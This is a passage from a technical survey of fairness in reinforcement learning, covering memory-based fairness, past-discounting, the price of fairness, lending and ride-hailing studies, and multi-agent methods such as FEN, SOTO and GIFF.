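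Alamdari and colleagues give each user a *status* at each moment, such as the number of vaccines received so far. They define four kinds of fairness, which differ in when the users' statuses count toward the score.

| Kind of fairness | When the statuses count |
|---|---|
| Long-term | Once, at the end |
| Periodic | At regular intervals, such as every month |
| Anytime | After every step |
| Bounded | Whenever a chosen condition holds, such as after each million vaccines |

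Except in the long-term version, the designer also has to combine the results of several checks, for instance by taking their average or minimum. Suppose the score at each month's end is the smaller country's total so far. Under the first plan the scores are 0, 0, 20,000 and 40,000, which average 15,000. Under the second they are 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, which average 25,000. The plans score equally on long-term fairness, but the second scores higher on monthly checks.

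Scoring each month separately does not show whether the same user was behind every time. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also consider adding up each user's difference from the mean over time, so that being ahead in one month can offset being behind in another. If the company can send only one shipment of 20,000 a month, the order A, B, B, A puts country A 10,000 above the mean after the first month and 10,000 below it after the third, which sums to zero. The order A, B, A, B puts country A ahead after both the first and third months. Whether an early lead makes up for a later deficit depends on the disease, since vaccines may save more lives early in an outbreak.

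The time between checks also matters. Checking every two months would show no unfairness in either order, because the countries are equal at each check. With very frequent checks, equality can be impossible. A shop that bakes one doughnut at a time cannot keep five customers equal after every doughnut, so the score can only limit how far apart they get.

### Learning with a memory

The current state alone gives the controller no record of who received what in the past. Alamdari and colleagues add a memory to the state, such as a count of the doughnuts each customer has had, and use a rule to update it after every step. If the state and memory together determine the fairness score at each step, that score can serve as an ordinary reward, and a standard algorithm can maximise its discounted sum.

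They prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the status can take only finitely many values and a finite-state machine can track its current value. A running total fails this condition if runs can go on forever, but in practice runs end, so the totals are bounded.

A memory makes training slower, because the controller has to learn what to do for every combination of state and memory. FairQCM, the method Alamdari and colleagues propose, uses each experience to work out what would have happened with other memories, and adds these imagined experiences to the training data. Suppose five customers have had (4, 2, 5, 1, 3) doughnuts and the controller gives one to the fourth. The memory becomes (4, 2, 5, 2, 3), and the program stores this experience. It can also work out the result for starting counts of (5, 3, 6, 2, 4), because the same customers would have been at the counter, the memory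 would have become (5, 3, 6, 3, 4), and the formula gives the reward.

This works only if the memory does not affect how the world behaves. For example, residents may stop ordering after a dispatcher refuses them many times. An imagined experience with a different history of refusals would then be wrong, unless the state includes their loss of interest.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the tabular version of the method converges to the best policy under the usual conditions. They also tested a version with a deep Q-network in two simulations, each repeated ten times.

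In the first, five customers were each at the counter 80% of the time, and the controller handed out 100 doughnuts one by one. To calculate the reward at each step, one was added to the number of doughnuts each customer had received, and the logarithms of the results were summed. The reward was zero if the controller offered the doughnut to somebody who was absent. FairQCM reached higher accumulated Nash welfare than networks that stored the counts without imagined experiences. It also beat a recurrent network, which has to learn what to remember, although the recurrent network learned sooner not to waste doughnuts.

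The second simulation was a bank with four possible borrowers in two groups. Borrowers in one group started with a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and those in the other with a 90% chance. The bank had to make a profit of at least 10% while keeping the number of loans to each group as equal as possible throughout. All methods made the required profit, and FairQCM kept the numbers of loans closest. However, this measure of fairness counted every loan as a benefit, even when the borrower failed to repay it and their credit score fell as a result.

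Some of FairQCM's advantage in the doughnut problem may come from larger batches. Its network learned from 2,048 experiences at a time, while the networks with the same kind of memory but no imagined experiences learned from 64. However, the purpose of the method is to fill larger batches without more real experience.

### Forgetting the distant past

Running totals cause trouble in long runs because they keep growing. A network that has learned to act when users have about 50 units each may not know what to do when they have 5,000. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose that the controller gradually forget. If uᵢ is what user i receives at the current step, the memory Zᵢ changes by the rule

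Zᵢ ← γₚZᵢ + uᵢ

The *past-discount factor* γₚ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the controller counts only the current reward, and at 1 it also counts every past reward in full. For any value below 1, the memory cannot exceed the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γₚ, however long the run lasts. The *half-life* is the number of steps after which a past reward counts half as much.

| γₚ | Half-life in steps | Largest memory if rewards are at most 1 |
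|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 |

Kumar and Yeoh also considered storing each user's average instead of the total. The average stays small, but the controller needs the number of steps so far to update it, and that number grows without limit. After 10,000 steps, a new reward barely changes the average, so the network gets little feedback on whether its latest decision was fair.

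In their experiments, a controller trained with PPO gave out two indivisible resources per step among ten users. A resource was always worth between 0.8 and 1 to two of the users, and between 0 and 1 to the others. The reward weighted changes in fairness at 0.9 and total benefit at 0.1. Runs lasted from 100 to 10,000 steps, and they repeated every setting ten times. They measured inequality by the Gini index of the users' true totals, with no earlier benefits forgotten.

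A controller with no memory favoured the two advantaged users. One with a perfect memory did well in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps its results were as unequal as with no memory. Controllers that gradually forgot kept inequality low even in the longest runs. A factor of 0.9 was enough under Nash welfare, but maximin needed 0.99 because the lowest return changes only when the worst-off user receives something.

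Kumar and Yeoh's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that forgetting is a practical necessity, because a perfect memory may only slow learning down. Every controller trained for a million steps, which is 10,000 runs of 100 steps but only 100 runs of 10,000 steps. They report that some controllers doing badly seemed to be catching up by the end of training.

Another way to keep the numbers small is to store only how far each user is ahead of the lowest, as Alamdari and colleagues did in one of the memories they tested. These differences stay small as long as the controller keeps the users close together. Under maximin or the generalised Gini function, they contain everything the controller needs to compare its options. Kumar and Yeoh did not test this method.

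They also defend forgetting on moral grounds. Suppose Alice is the only user for ten steps and gets one unit at each, and then Bob joins. With a perfect memory and the maximin rule, Bob gets everything for the next ten steps. This seems unfair to Alice, who took nothing from him. With γₚ = 0.9, Bob gets the next five units. They then take turns, and Alice stays about five units ahead.

But the memory contains only amounts, not the reasons for them. If Bob had been there from the start and the controller had refused him ten times, the numbers would be identical, and he would get the same five units. A better remedy for Alice's complaint is to start counting when both users are present. She then wouldn't have to make up for Bob's absence, and Bob would still keep his full claim if the controller had neglected him.

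Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research in which people judge distant events less harshly and forgive old wrongs more readily. This describes how people feel, but it does not show that old harms matter less, or that whoever caused a harm may decide when to forget it. They themselves say that a full memory suits health care and education funding, where old disparities matter. Their experiments could not show the moral harm of forgetting, because no user began with an old disadvantage. The two favoured users kept their advantage throughout, so even a short memory was enough to detect it.

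The half-life also depends on what counts as a step. If a dispatcher receives 500 requests a day and uses γₚ = 0.99, a refusal has less than 1% of its original weight by the same time the next day, so almost no trace of a morning spent neglecting one district would remain in its memory a day later. For late parcels, a memory of a week or two might be long enough. For a lost year of schooling, the half-life would have to be decades, and the memory would then grow almost as large as a complete record.

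## What fairness costs in total benefit

Whether a controller applies its fairness rule to averages or to every run, following the rule may lower the total. The *price of fairness* expresses this loss as a share of the greatest possible total:

price of fairness = (greatest total − total under the fair policy) / greatest total

In the running example, P1 gives the greatest total benefit, 13 units. The total is 0.5 units (3.8%) lower under P2, 2 units (15.4%) lower under P3, and 4 units (30.8%) lower under P4. Guaranteeing each user an average of 3 units lowers the total by 7.7% relative to P1, and using the proportionally fair mixture of P2 and P3 lowers it by 13.5%.

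The price of fairness depends on the units of the users' returns, even when the choice of policy does not. In the earlier example where a smaller unit doubled user 2's returns, P2 and P3 tie for the highest total, so the price of the proportionally fair mixture drops from 13.5% to zero, although the controller does exactly what it did before. A price of fairness therefore means little unless a unit of return is worth about the same to every user.

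### How high the price can go

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) proved limits on the share of total benefit lost to fairness. These limits depend only on the number of users. Their motivating example was air traffic. Delays cost US airlines about $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had proposed schedules that would reduce this cost. Most of the proposals were not adopted, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off. An efficient schedule does not deliver its higher total benefit if those airlines can block it.

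The main theorem assumes that returns are nonnegative and that the set of reachable returns is convex, bounded and closed (it includes its own boundary). It also assumes that all users have the same *best possible return*, meaning the most a user could get if the controller ignored everyone else. With n users, the limits are then

proportional fairness: price ≤ 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

maximin fairness: price ≤ 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

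Here "maximin" includes the leximin rule for breaking ties. The formulas give 1 − 1.83/2 ≈ 0.09 and 1 − 8/9 ≈ 0.11 for two users, and 1 − 19/100 = 0.81 and 1 − 400/10,201 ≈ 0.96 for 100 users.

| Users | Limit for proportional fairness | Limit for maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

A communication network shows how the loss can get so large. Ten links form a chain, and each can carry one unit of data. Ten users each need a different link, and 90 others need all ten. Serving only the ten users with short routes gives the greatest total, 10. Proportional fairness gives each of them 0.1 and each of the other 90 users 0.01, for a total of 1.9. That is a loss of 81%, exactly the limit. It is this large because each unit sent over all ten links takes one unit from each of the ten short-route users.

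The limit for maximin is exact for any number of users, but Bertsimas and colleagues showed this for proportional fairness only when the number of users is a perfect square. For two users, the true worst case under proportional fairness is a loss of about 6.7%. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) extends the exact results to any number of users and to users with different best returns.

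These limits carry over to reinforcement learning because the set of expected returns is convex when a controller may randomise, but they do not apply to fairness within each run. Suppose the only outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.05, 0.05). A controller evaluated on expected returns can choose between the first two with equal probability, which gives each user an average of 0.5 and loses no total benefit. A controller that maximises Nash welfare in every run must choose (0.05, 0.05), which loses 90% of the total benefit.

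The main theorem doesn't cover the running example, because user 1 could get up to 12 units and user 2 only 4.5. P4 can therefore lose 30.8% of the maximum total return without contradicting the theorem's 11.1% limit for two users. A second theorem by Bertsimas and colleagues covers unequal best returns, and in this case it limits the loss to 43.0% for proportional fairness and 38.9% for maximin. But their maximin rule first divides each user's return by that user's best possible return. In the running example, this rule uses P2 and P3 about equally often and gives each user five-sevenths of their best return, or (8.57, 3.21), which loses 9.3% of the maximum total.

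Plain maximin, which compares the returns themselves and picks P4, has no such protection. For example, if a controller with only two users can reach returns of (100, 0), (1, 1) or any mixture of them, plain maximin picks (1, 1) and loses 98% of the highest possible total.

### When a longer horizon helps

Fairness may reduce total benefit less over time if serving people now makes them easier or more profitable to serve later. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies this in a simplified model of lending. Each applicant belongs to one of two groups and has a credit score, and applicants with higher scores are more likely to repay. Repayment earns the lender a profit and raises the applicant's score, while default loses the lender money and lowers the score. A lending policy is fair if the gap between the groups' average scores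 afterwards is no larger than a permitted amount. The price of fairness is the share of profit the lender gives up to meet this limit, so it excludes applicants' own gains and losses.

With a single round of lending, the loss in total benefit can approach 100% as the permitted gap between the groups' scores approaches zero. In the proof, the two groups start with almost equal scores. Everyone in group A would repay, so every loan to them is profitable and raises their scores. The lender only breaks even on group B, whose scores would hardly change. To keep the groups' scores close, the lender must refuse nearly everyone in group A, which is levelling down because the refusals don't help group B.

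Jabbari and Wang add that fairness can reduce total benefit just as much when the groups' score distributions are nearly identical. That is true only if the permitted gap is even smaller than the difference between the distributions. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the distributions would match if 1% of the people in one group had different scores. The most profitable policy treats equal scores equally, so it leaves a gap of at most 0.01. If the lender may leave a gap of 0.01 or more, it can use that policy without losing any profit.

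Over many rounds, the lender can follow an investment policy, lending to people whose scores it expects to rise even if it expects to lose money on some of them at first. Under the theorems' assumptions, almost all of these people eventually reach the top score, and from then on the fair lender earns about as much as one that only maximises profit. The early losses shrink as a share of the total.

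A lender under a fairness constraint might earn nothing for 20 rounds and normal profits afterwards. It would lose 50% of its total profit over 40 rounds, 10% over 200 and 1% over 2,000. But these figures weight distant profits the same as immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the loss stays above 64% no matter how many rounds are counted.

The theorems also need strong assumptions. Either defaults must be very rare among the people the lender selects, or the lender must make each person several loans before updating their score. The lender never lends to people if it expects both to lose money on them and their scores to fall, so the permitted gap must be wide enough to allow for the difference these people leave between the groups.

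Jabbari and Wang tested single rounds with real credit scores, but used only synthetic scores for the long run. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, the investment policy produced a smaller gap and more profit than a policy that maximised profit in each round. The higher profit was possible because maximising each round's profit separately did not maximise the total over 100 rounds.

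A delivery company is in a worse position than the lender. The drive to a sparse district will take as long next year as it does today, so the company bears the cost of serving it every year. A longer horizon helps only if reliable service attracts more orders there and a van can make several deliveries on each trip.

### True trade-offs and poor training

By definition, the price of fairness can't be negative. If a fair learner achieves a higher total than a learner trained to maximise the total, the latter has not found the best policy. This happened in the crop-harvesting simulation, where the total was 17% higher under GGF-DQN than under ordinary DQN. The wireless networks that Iradukunda and colleagues trained without a fairness term show a similar pattern, since the more stable learner was also the fairer one.

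Fairness sometimes doesn't reduce the total benefit at all. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) prove this in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* for systems whose users are interchangeable, such as taxi drivers with the same car, the same options and the same chances of starting in each place. If the jobs in the policy with the highest total are assigned to the drivers at random, the total stays the same and every driver has the same expected return. No policy can do better under a symmetric, concave welfare function such as the generalised Gini function. When that function's weights add up to 1, a policy's score can't exceed its average return, and the randomised policy already achieves the highest possible average.

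Tu and colleagues tested the idea in a taxi simulation based on New York trip records. A deep network set prices and decided how many taxis should make each trip, and a random rule chose the drivers. They compared this system with a method that also learned prices but optimised dispatch one step at a time. The table gives results for four zones in Midtown, with weights that halve at each rank.

| Taxis | Method | Average driver return | Generalised Gini score |
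|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Deep reinforcement learning | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| 10 | One-step dispatch | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| 60 | Deep reinforcement learning | 45.9 | 44.2 |
| 60 | One-step dispatch | 29.9 | 28.0 |

The better planner did better on both average return and the generalised Gini score. When Tu and colleagues kept the same network but always gave jobs to the lowest-numbered taxis, the average return hardly changed, but the generalised Gini score fell clearly because returns were less equal. Removing that inequality therefore barely reduced the total benefit. This result depends on the drivers being alike, whereas the residents of sparse and dense districts differ.

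In the same study, on a larger map with 60 taxis, a rule that gave the next job to the driver with the lowest income scored 38% below the deep network on the combined objective of platform revenue and driver welfare. Much of this gap may have come from pricing rather than from fairness, because the rule used a fixed price multiplier of 5.10, while the network's averaged 3.04. Taxis were busy 36% of the time under the rule, compared with 83% under the network.

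*HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) studies passengers' waiting times using ride-hailing records from Shenzhen (1,200 vehicles) and New York (800 vehicles). The reward penalises long waits and deviations from a benchmark wait for each area and hour, and a constraint limits how often drivers are sent to areas they avoid. The table shows how much each method reduced the average wait and the unfairness between areas, compared with a dispatcher that minimises waits in each time slot separately.

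| Method | Average wait, Shenzhen | Unfairness, Shenzhen | Average wait, New York | Unfairness, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, each driver learns separately | −1.0% | 2.3% | −3.0% | 4.4% |
| Lag-TRPO, same fairness reward as HCRide | 3.8% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| HCRide aiming for equal waits | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| HCRide with maximin | 5.4% | 10.0% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| HCRide | 5.5% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 15.1% |

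HCRide was best on both measures. Lag-TRPO had the same fairness reward but did worse on both, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to poorer exploration and updating. Much of HCRide's advantage over the other learners may therefore come from training. Jiang and colleagues did not compare HCRide with a version trained with the same effort on waiting time alone, which would show how much fairness lengthens waits. The benchmark also allows longer waits in areas where few drivers like to work, so the system can count as fair even if passengers in an unpopular suburb wait much longer than others.

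*RideSkill* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison by varying the strength of a fairness adjustment within one ride-sharing system. A stronger adjustment narrowed the income gaps between vehicles with little effect on performance. The adjustment helped less when the system also moved idle vehicles to busy areas, because those vehicles usually had low incomes and moving them had already reduced the gaps.

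Giving up more total benefit doesn't always make outcomes fairer. In the ride-pooling tests of *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025), giving one fairness adjustment enough weight made the number of trips per driver less equal than using no adjustment.

Researchers also need to check whose benefit a study measures. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Real-Time Electric Vehicle Charging Management* (2026) reports that a deep Q-network delivered 919.5 kWh in the evening peak, against 872.1 kWh for a simple rule, and raised a balance index from 0.743 to 0.760. The index measures how evenly the load was spread over four charging stations, so drivers could still have had very unequal waits.

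### When people respond to redistribution

These calculations treat the reachable returns as fixed, but people may work less, leave or change their plans when a system redistributes benefit. Suppose one worker produces 1 unit and another produces 9, and a planner taxes both at the same rate and shares the revenue equally. If neither worker responded to the tax, a rate of 100% would give each of them 5 units without reducing the total.

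Now suppose that each worker's output falls in proportion to the share they keep. At a tax of 50%, total output drops from 10 to 5 and the workers end up with 1.5 and 3.5. The poorer worker's income peaks at 1.56, with a tax of 37.5%, so even a planner who cared only about that income would go no higher. At 75% the poorer worker's income is back to 1, and at 100% nobody produces anything.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) used deep reinforcement learning to study such responses in *The AI Economist*. Simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. A planner set tax rates for each income bracket and shared the revenue equally among the workers. Workers and planner learned together, so the planner had to find taxes that still worked after the workers had adapted. Its taxes balanced equality and productivity better than a free market,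 a schedule modelled on US federal taxes or a standard formula from tax theory, even though some workers learned to lower their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes.

The planner's score in those experiments was total income multiplied by an equality index based on the Gini index. This product is equivalent to a generalised Gini function. With four workers, the weights from the lowest income to the highest are proportional to 3, 2, 1 and 0, so extra income for the richest worker alone adds nothing to the score. A planner with different weights would accept a different loss of output.

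*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulated workers with language models. Each model simulates a person with a background drawn from US census statistics and outputs how much that person works, while another model generates the tax rates. This allows more varied responses than a fixed formula for effort, but the accuracy of the estimated loss in total benefit from redistribution depends on how well the models imitate real workers.

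## Fairness with many users and many learning agents

In the tax simulations, a central planner learned alongside the workers. Many systems have no such planner, and each vehicle, junction or device learns its own policy. Researchers call this *multi-agent reinforcement learning* and each learner an *agent*. An agent may be a user, such as a taxi driver, or serve several users, as a traffic light does.

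Fairness is harder to learn in this setting, partly because no agent sees everyone's returns. The gradients in earlier sections weight each user by rank or by level of return, and an agent that sees only its own reward cannot calculate either weight. An agent that yields to a worse-off one also loses reward, and it cannot tell from its own experience that anyone gained.

A designer who trains all the agents can change their rewards to encourage helping others. This is harder when the agents represent different people. *The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) gives the examples of households that run appliances at inconvenient hours to prevent blackouts, and cyclists who use a more distant station so that the operator has fewer bikes to move. People who are inconvenienced more than others may stop taking part, which makes the whole system work less well.

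Independent agents also lose the benefit of a shared coin toss. Suppose two agents want to use the same server, which gives 1 unit to an agent that tries it alone and nothing to either if both try at once. A central controller can toss a coin to decide who uses it, which gives each agent an expected 0.5 units. If the agents decide separately and each tries half of the time, each succeeds only a quarter of the time, and no other pair of probabilities is better for both. They can reach expected returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the midpoint, so the set of reachable returns is no longer convex. Taking turns would solve the problem, but the agents have to learn whose turn it is.

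### FEN: a reward for staying near the mean

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed an early general method, the Fair-Efficient Network (FEN). They measured fairness by the coefficient of variation of the agents' average rewards. No agent can minimise this alone, because it depends on what everyone does. Jiang and Lu therefore assume that one agent hardly affects the mean, and give each agent i its own reward:

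r̂ᵢ = (ū / c) / (ε + |uᵢ/ū − 1|)

Here uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the mean of these averages over all agents, c is the largest reward available in one step, and ε is a small constant (0.1 in the experiments). Suppose four agents share a server, c is 1 and the mean is 0.25. An agent whose average equals the mean gets 2.5. An agent 10% above or below the mean gets 1.25, and one with an average of zero or twice the mean gets about 0.23.

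A single network had difficulty learning from this reward, because the best action in a given situation depends on how the agent compares with the others. FEN therefore gives each agent a *controller* and four *sub-policies*. The controller learns from r̂ᵢ and picks a sub-policy every 25 or 50 steps. One sub-policy maximises the agent's ordinary reward. The other three get a reward for reaching situations in which the controller is likely to choose them, plus a bonus for varied actions, so they learn distinct behaviours. In one game, these three learned to wait in different corners, away from the targets. The trained controller tended to choose the reward-maximising sub-policy when its agent was below the mean and the others when it was above.

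A small group of agents can calculate ū by sharing their rewards. In a large group, they can use a *gossip algorithm*, in which each agent repeatedly moves its estimate towards those of its neighbours:

ūᵢ ← ūᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(ūⱼ − ūᵢ), with wᵢⱼ = 1 / (max(dᵢ, dⱼ) + 1)

The sum runs over agent i's neighbours, and dᵢ is its number of neighbours. If three agents in a line start with 0, 3 and 6, one round gives 1, 3 and 5. Further rounds bring the estimates closer to the true mean of 3, although the agents at the two ends never communicate directly.

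Jiang and Lu tested FEN in three games, with five training runs per method. In Job Scheduling, four agents move around a 5 × 5 grid, and whichever agent occupies one particular square gets a reward of 1 per step.

| Method | Square in use | Coefficient of variation | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEN | 90% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| FEN without sub-policies | 57% | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
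| Each agent maximises its own reward | 96% | 1.57 | 0 | 0.88 |
| All agents maximise the average | 84% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| All agents maximise the minimum | 47% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Maximin did badly because an individual agent has little influence on the lowest return. One central network with the same objective did even worse because it had to learn all four agents' actions together. It kept the square in use only 12% of the time.

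In Matthew Effect, where ten agents grow larger and faster with each catch, selfish agents made 791 catches in total, ranging from 1 to 202 per agent. FEN agents made 830, ranging from 79 to 94 per agent. Growth stops at a maximum size, so a catch helps the team more when it goes to an agent that can still grow. In the third game, five agents each made a different part of a product. Every product needed a part from each agent, so a team could be efficient only if its agents' output was balanced. FEN teams assembled 48 products, and the alternatives assembled between 9 and 23.

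Jiang and Lu prove that the best policies under their reward are both equal and efficient, but they assume that the agents can divide the resources in any proportion. Without that assumption, FEN can level down. In the running example, P4 gives both users 4.5, so with c = 1 each agent's reward is 45. A policy that gave them 4.5 and 9 would dominate P4, but one agent would be a third below the mean and the other a third above, so each agent's reward would drop to about 15.6.

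FEN's results in Job Scheduling were much less equal in Nguyen and colleagues' tests (see the section on constraints), so its success here may depend on the training setup.

### SOTO: learn to benefit, then to share

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that FEN assumes equal access to resources and that a low coefficient of variation does not guarantee efficiency. They maximise a welfare function instead, such as the generalised Gini function (GGF) or the α-fair score. They also distinguish users from agents, so that one agent can serve several users and see only their rewards. Agent i changes its policy πᵢ in the direction

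E[ (Σₖ vₖAₖ) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) ]

where oᵢ is what the agent observes and aᵢ is its action. The weight vₖ of user k comes from the user's rank or level of return, as in the earlier gradients. The agent that serves user k estimates the advantage Aₖ from its own observations and sends it to the others.

This combined signal makes it hard for an agent to learn whether a good result came from its own action or another agent's. SOTO, short for "self-oriented, team-oriented", therefore gives each agent two policy networks. The self-oriented network learns only to benefit the agent's own users, while the team-oriented network learns from the welfare function. The team-oriented network's inputs include the self-oriented network's action probabilities and the estimated returns of the neighbours' users. When the agent's own users are behind, the team-oriented network can copy those probabilities.

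At the start of training, agents use only the self-oriented network. The probability of using it falls steadily to zero halfway through training. Zimmer and colleagues reason that an agent must know how to obtain a benefit before it can learn to share it. Switching gradually worked better than training one network after the other, and SOTO did worse when they replaced the self-oriented network with an untrained one.

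In Matthew Effect, SOTO with the GGF beat FEN on the total, the minimum and the coefficient of variation. A harder test simulated a 3 × 3 grid of junctions with one agent per traffic light. Selfish agents did worse than lights on a well-timed fixed cycle. SOTO had the shortest waits, while FEN failed to converge and had the longest total wait. Some junctions have more traffic than others whatever the lights do, so the agents lacked the equal access that FEN assumes.

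The users in this test were the junctions, not the drivers. A driver who meets several red lights in a row may have a very slow journey even if the total wait at each junction is moderate. Zimmer and colleagues left cases like this, where several agents affect one user, for later work.

The SOTO paper proves that training approaches the best possible score, up to an error that depends on the agents' estimates and on how strongly the agents affect one another. The proof assumes that each user's return is a concave function of the networks' parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks. Estimating advantages separately also had a drawback in the Job Scheduling experiments, where methods with one critic for the whole team gave more equal results than SOTO. With ten agents in Matthew Effect, however, the methods with a central critic did poorly.

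### Updating the agents in turn

When all agents change their policies at once, each one adapts to behaviour that the others are about to abandon. Two vans might both move to a neglected district, for example, and leave another district with none. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, update the agents one at a time in random order, and each update takes account of those before it. The agents share one objective, the sum of α-fair scores of their expected returns, which the method calculates for each starting state and then averages. The *fair advantage* of a joint action a in state s is

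A_F(s, a) = Σᵢ Aᵢ(s, a) / (ν + Vᵢ)^α

Here Vᵢ is agent i's expected return from the start of the run and ν is a small positive constant. Actions that help agents with low returns therefore get more weight.

During training, the program has runs only from the current policy π, so it cannot directly measure how a new policy π′ would score. It uses a *surrogate objective* L(π′), the discounted sum of the fair advantages that π′ would earn in the states that π visits. Xu and colleagues prove that

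score(π′) − score(π) ≥ L(π′) − C × D(π, π′)

where D measures the largest change in action probabilities in any state. The right-hand side is zero if nothing changes, so an update that maximises it can never lower the score. They split it into one term per agent, which makes the updates in turn possible.

They also prove that the joint policies approach *Nash equilibria*, in which no agent can raise the shared score by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium can still score below the best joint policy. For example, if two agents share a score of 1 when both choose A, 2 when both choose B and 0 otherwise, both choosing A is an equilibrium.

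The guarantee requires exact calculations, positive rewards and agents that see the full state. C can also be very large. With ten agents, γ = 0.99, α = 1, ν = 0.1 and advantages of at most 1, C is about 44 million, so the guaranteed updates would be tiny. The practical versions, α-fair HATRPO and α-fair HAPPO, limit the size of each update with methods that take less computation, but the proof does not cover these methods.

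Xu and colleagues tested both versions in two games about shared resources. In Common Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough unpicked. In CleanUp, apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river. The fair versions collected slightly more apples in Common Harvest than the same algorithms trained on the total, and divided them more equally. In CleanUp, the gain in apples was minimal. Higher values of α generally gave more equal results, but values above 1 made training unstable because the slowest learners dominated the objective.

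FMAPPO, an earlier method, maximises Nash welfare without this guarantee. It matched α-fair HATRPO in Common Harvest and seemed to do better than both new methods in CleanUp, so the experiments show no practical benefit from the guarantee. Small differences are hard to judge because the shaded bands in the plots show variation within a stretch of training, not between training runs.

### GIFF: correcting a central allocation

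A company that already has agents trained on ordinary rewards may not want to retrain them. Kumar and Yeoh's method GIFF, from *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, changes only how a central arbitrator uses the agents' estimates. At every step, each agent reports Q(a), the future return it expects from each option a. The arbitrator normally picks the combination of options with the highest total that the available resources allow. GIFF replaces each Q(a) with

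(1 − β)Q(a) + β(ΔF(a) + δK(a))

The parameter β sets the weight on fairness. ΔF(a) is how much a chosen fairness measure F would rise if the agent's total so far grew by Q(a). To compute the correction K(a), GIFF takes ΔF(a), subtracts the average rise in F if another eligible agent took option a instead, and multiplies the result by how much better a is than the agent's worst option. The parameter δ sets the strength of the correction.

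Suppose two drivers have earned 10 and 2, a trip is worth 2 to either of them, and F is the sum of the logarithms of their earnings. The trip raises F by 0.18 if the first driver takes it and by 0.69 if the second does, so K is −1.02 for the first driver and +1.02 for the second. With β = 1 and no correction, GIFF still scores the trip above staying idle for the first driver, because 0.18 is positive. With δ = 0.3, the trip's value for that driver falls to −0.12, so staying idle scores higher.

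The correction was essential in a test where four agents shared one job for 100 steps and every handover took one step, which earned no reward. The total reward is 100 if one agent keeps the job, 50 if the agents hand it over constantly, and 96 under the best fair plan, which gives each agent 24. Without the correction, the agent with the job never gave it up. With the right β and δ, GIFF came close to the best fair plan. Kumar and Yeoh say that GIFF needs no information about the length of the run, but they chose β and δ by comparing results from runs of that length.

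In a simulation of morning ride-pooling in Manhattan with 1,000 vehicles, GIFF generally lost less service for a given gain in fairness than Simple Incentives, an earlier method designed for ride-pooling. A variant of Simple Incentives matched GIFF on fairness between passengers, but it made drivers' trips less equal when its adjustment was given a high weight.

A third test used data on homelessness prevention. The arbitrator assigned households to one of four kinds of help, based on fixed predictions of each household's chance of becoming homeless again. Each of Kumar and Yeoh's 38 experiments compared groups defined by one feature, such as race or family size. For 90% of the features, GIFF could reduce the Gini index between groups by 60%. Each experiment protected only one grouping, so the results do not show that a single allocation can be fair by both race and family size.

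Kumar and Yeoh prove that, for four fairness measures, the sum of the separate gains ΔF never exceeds the combined gain. The proof assumes that Q equals each agent's immediate reward, whereas Q normally also includes rewards from much later. It also leaves out the correction K, which the job test depended on.

### Counting users instead of naming them

Central planning becomes difficult with many users because the number of joint states grows exponentially. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which each user has a small decision process and only limits on shared resources connect them. In the main example, a company can replace only a few of its ageing machines at each step. 100 machines, each in one of three states of wear, have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint states. If the machines are interchangeable, the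 planner needs only the number in each state, which leaves 5,151 possibilities.

Fairness concerns individuals, but the counts do not identify them. This is not a problem if the users are interchangeable because, as the previous section explained, random assignment then gives them all the same expected return without lowering the total. The planner can therefore use the counts to maximise the average return, then choose at random which users in the same state get each action.

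Tu and colleagues extended this result in 2026 to a platform with its own state, decisions and revenue, such as a taxi company that sets prices. The reduction is exact under the following conditions:

- All users have the same possible states and actions, the same rewards and transition probabilities, and the same use of resources for each action.
- Swapping users does not change the probability of any starting state.
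- The platform's revenue and next state depend on how many users in each state take each action, not on which users they are.
- The welfare function is concave and impartial, never falls when somebody gains, and equals c when everyone has c. The GGF and the geometric mean qualify.

It also applies only to the welfare of expected returns. In a single run, random assignment may give one driver several good trips and another none. To make every run fair, a planner would have to include each driver's income so far in that driver's state, and the number of possible counts would grow quickly.

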